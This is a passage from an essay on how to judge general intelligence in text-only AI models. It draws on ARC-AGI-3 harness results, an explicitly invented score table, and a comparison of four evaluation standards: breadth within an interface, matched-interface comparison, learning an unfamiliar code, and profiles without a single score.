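The gap is not evidence about sight, because by ARC Prize's description the harnesses differ in what they let the model keep from one move to the next, and neither adds a sense. The high scores suggest that text can convey what a player needs to know in a game made of coloured cells. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had already argued this in the spring, with less evidence. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand, so the text format can't have caused the failure. But on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, which left open whether the cause was the format, memory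 or reasoning. Astra's results make the format a much less likely cause.

They don't show that a text-trained model could do the same, because Astra also accepts images, and training on pictures may have taught it how shapes behave on a grid. ARC Prize found that Astra rewrote its input as shorthand notes, recording, for example, the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. In Larkin and Simon's terms, it converted the grid into a representation that was easier for it to use. A text-trained model might do this too, but somebody would have to test one.

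The scores also don't show conclusively how Astra compares with people. Human players remember why they made their last move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in that respect. But people in the tests had no scratch pad, while both harnesses let Astra write things down. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. That may be a fair demand of an AGI, but a person who lost all unwritten thoughts after every move would also struggle.

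The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game is possible for some people, not that a typical person finishes them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. But as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

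### One invented result under four standards

A hypothetical result makes it easier to compare the standards researchers might use instead. Suppose examiners can present 100 puzzles either as coloured pictures or as rows of digits, and the scores are as follows.

| | By sight | From text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 45 |
| Text-only model | No score possible | 40 |

The model's score is 44% of the score of people who see the pictures and 89% of the score of people who read the same digits. The text format would explain 45 of the 50 points between the model and the people who see the pictures, and weaker reasoning the other 5, only if the digits lowered the model's score as much as they lower people's. Nobody can measure that effect for a model that can't take in pictures.

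A multimodal model could fill the empty cell. If it scored 20 by sight and 40 from text, text would be its better form, as it was for the models tested on ConceptARC, and comparing each side at its best would mean comparing 40 with 90. If it instead scored 85 by sight, testing it on digits would have missed most of its ability.

| Standard | What the examiner compares | Reading of the invented scores |
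|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a given interface | The model's results on many kinds of text task | 40 is one result among many, and the 90 is irrelevant |
| Matched-interface comparison | People and the model, both reading digits | 40 against 45, so the model is nearly at human level |
| Learning an unfamiliar interface | Improvement with practice on a code that is new to both | No verdict without scores before and after practice |
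| Profile without a single verdict | Every result, side by side | 40 from text and nothing by sight, against 45 and 90 |

A standard of breadth within a given interface, such as text, measures how many kinds of problem a system can handle through that interface. The imagined text-only system that makes no mistakes in text would get full marks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had something close to this in mind when they praised models for competence at tasks that people can pose and answer in language. The standard's weakness is that the result depends heavily on the choice of interface. A chess program is as broad as anything can be within an interface that accepts only chess moves. Text is far richer, but somebody still has to argue that it is rich enough, and a standard that takes the interface as given doesn't address that question.

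A matched-interface comparison gives people only text too, so it is the right way to find out whether a model reasons worse than people or merely receives less information. The imagined system would do at least as well as people under these conditions. A weak system may also do well, because the comparison leaves out what people gain from sight. If people were as bad as DeepSeek V4 Pro at recognising photographs written as numbers, the two would score the same, even though the people could name every photograph at a glance.

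Matching is also difficult. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) gave software agents 84 tasks in programs that run in a text window. The agents received the screen as plain text, as text with colour cues or as an image. Colour cues made no consistent difference, and success was lower with images. But the image version also used a different model, so the researchers couldn't attribute the drop to the images alone. A comparison of interfaces has to keep everything else the same, including the model, its memory and its tools.

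Testing how well a system learns an unfamiliar interface comes closest to Chollet's idea. An examiner could invent a code for simple pictures, give people and models the same labelled examples, and measure how fast each improves. If, after a day's practice with the digits, the people in the invented example rose from 45 to 70 and the model from 40 to 45, a near tie would become a clear human advantage. This standard doesn't require sight, and it would credit a blind person who learns to recognise objects from sounds or vibrations.

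It isn't clear how the imagined system would do on this standard, because a system can be perfect at tasks in familiar kinds of text and still be slow to learn a new code. Real text-only models can improve within one session, but they normally keep nothing afterwards, so they would do badly in any test that lasted for weeks. This standard doesn't measure knowledge or skill, so a very quick learner who knew almost nothing would pass.

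It is also hard to ensure that an interface is unfamiliar. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, its reasoning named the right colours for the digits, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, although they had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model's training data evidently included such puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a test built around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. An examiner would need many different codes and would have to keep replacing them.

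A profile does not combine results into a single score. Much like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but they argue that adding up the results requires arbitrary choices. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. They conclude that neither a strange mistake nor a brilliant score on one task is enough to determine whether a system has general intelligence.

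Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend a profile, but they keep a total and a pass mark of 100. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop both. The imagined text-only system would then have excellent results for everything in text and blanks for everything else, and nobody would have to decide how many blanks a general intelligence may have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still consider sight important, because making out objects in a cluttered scene takes very sophisticated processing, and leaving sight out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking.

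The drawback of a profile is that it doesn't establish whether a system is an AGI, which is what companies, journalists and people who write contracts want to know. Somebody also has to choose the rows, and a list with twenty kinds of writing and one of vision would make a text-only system look better than a list with the numbers reversed. Still, a profile preserves a difference that other standards can hide. A blind adult and a text-only model would both have a blank for sight, but only the adult would have entries for hearing, touch and movement.
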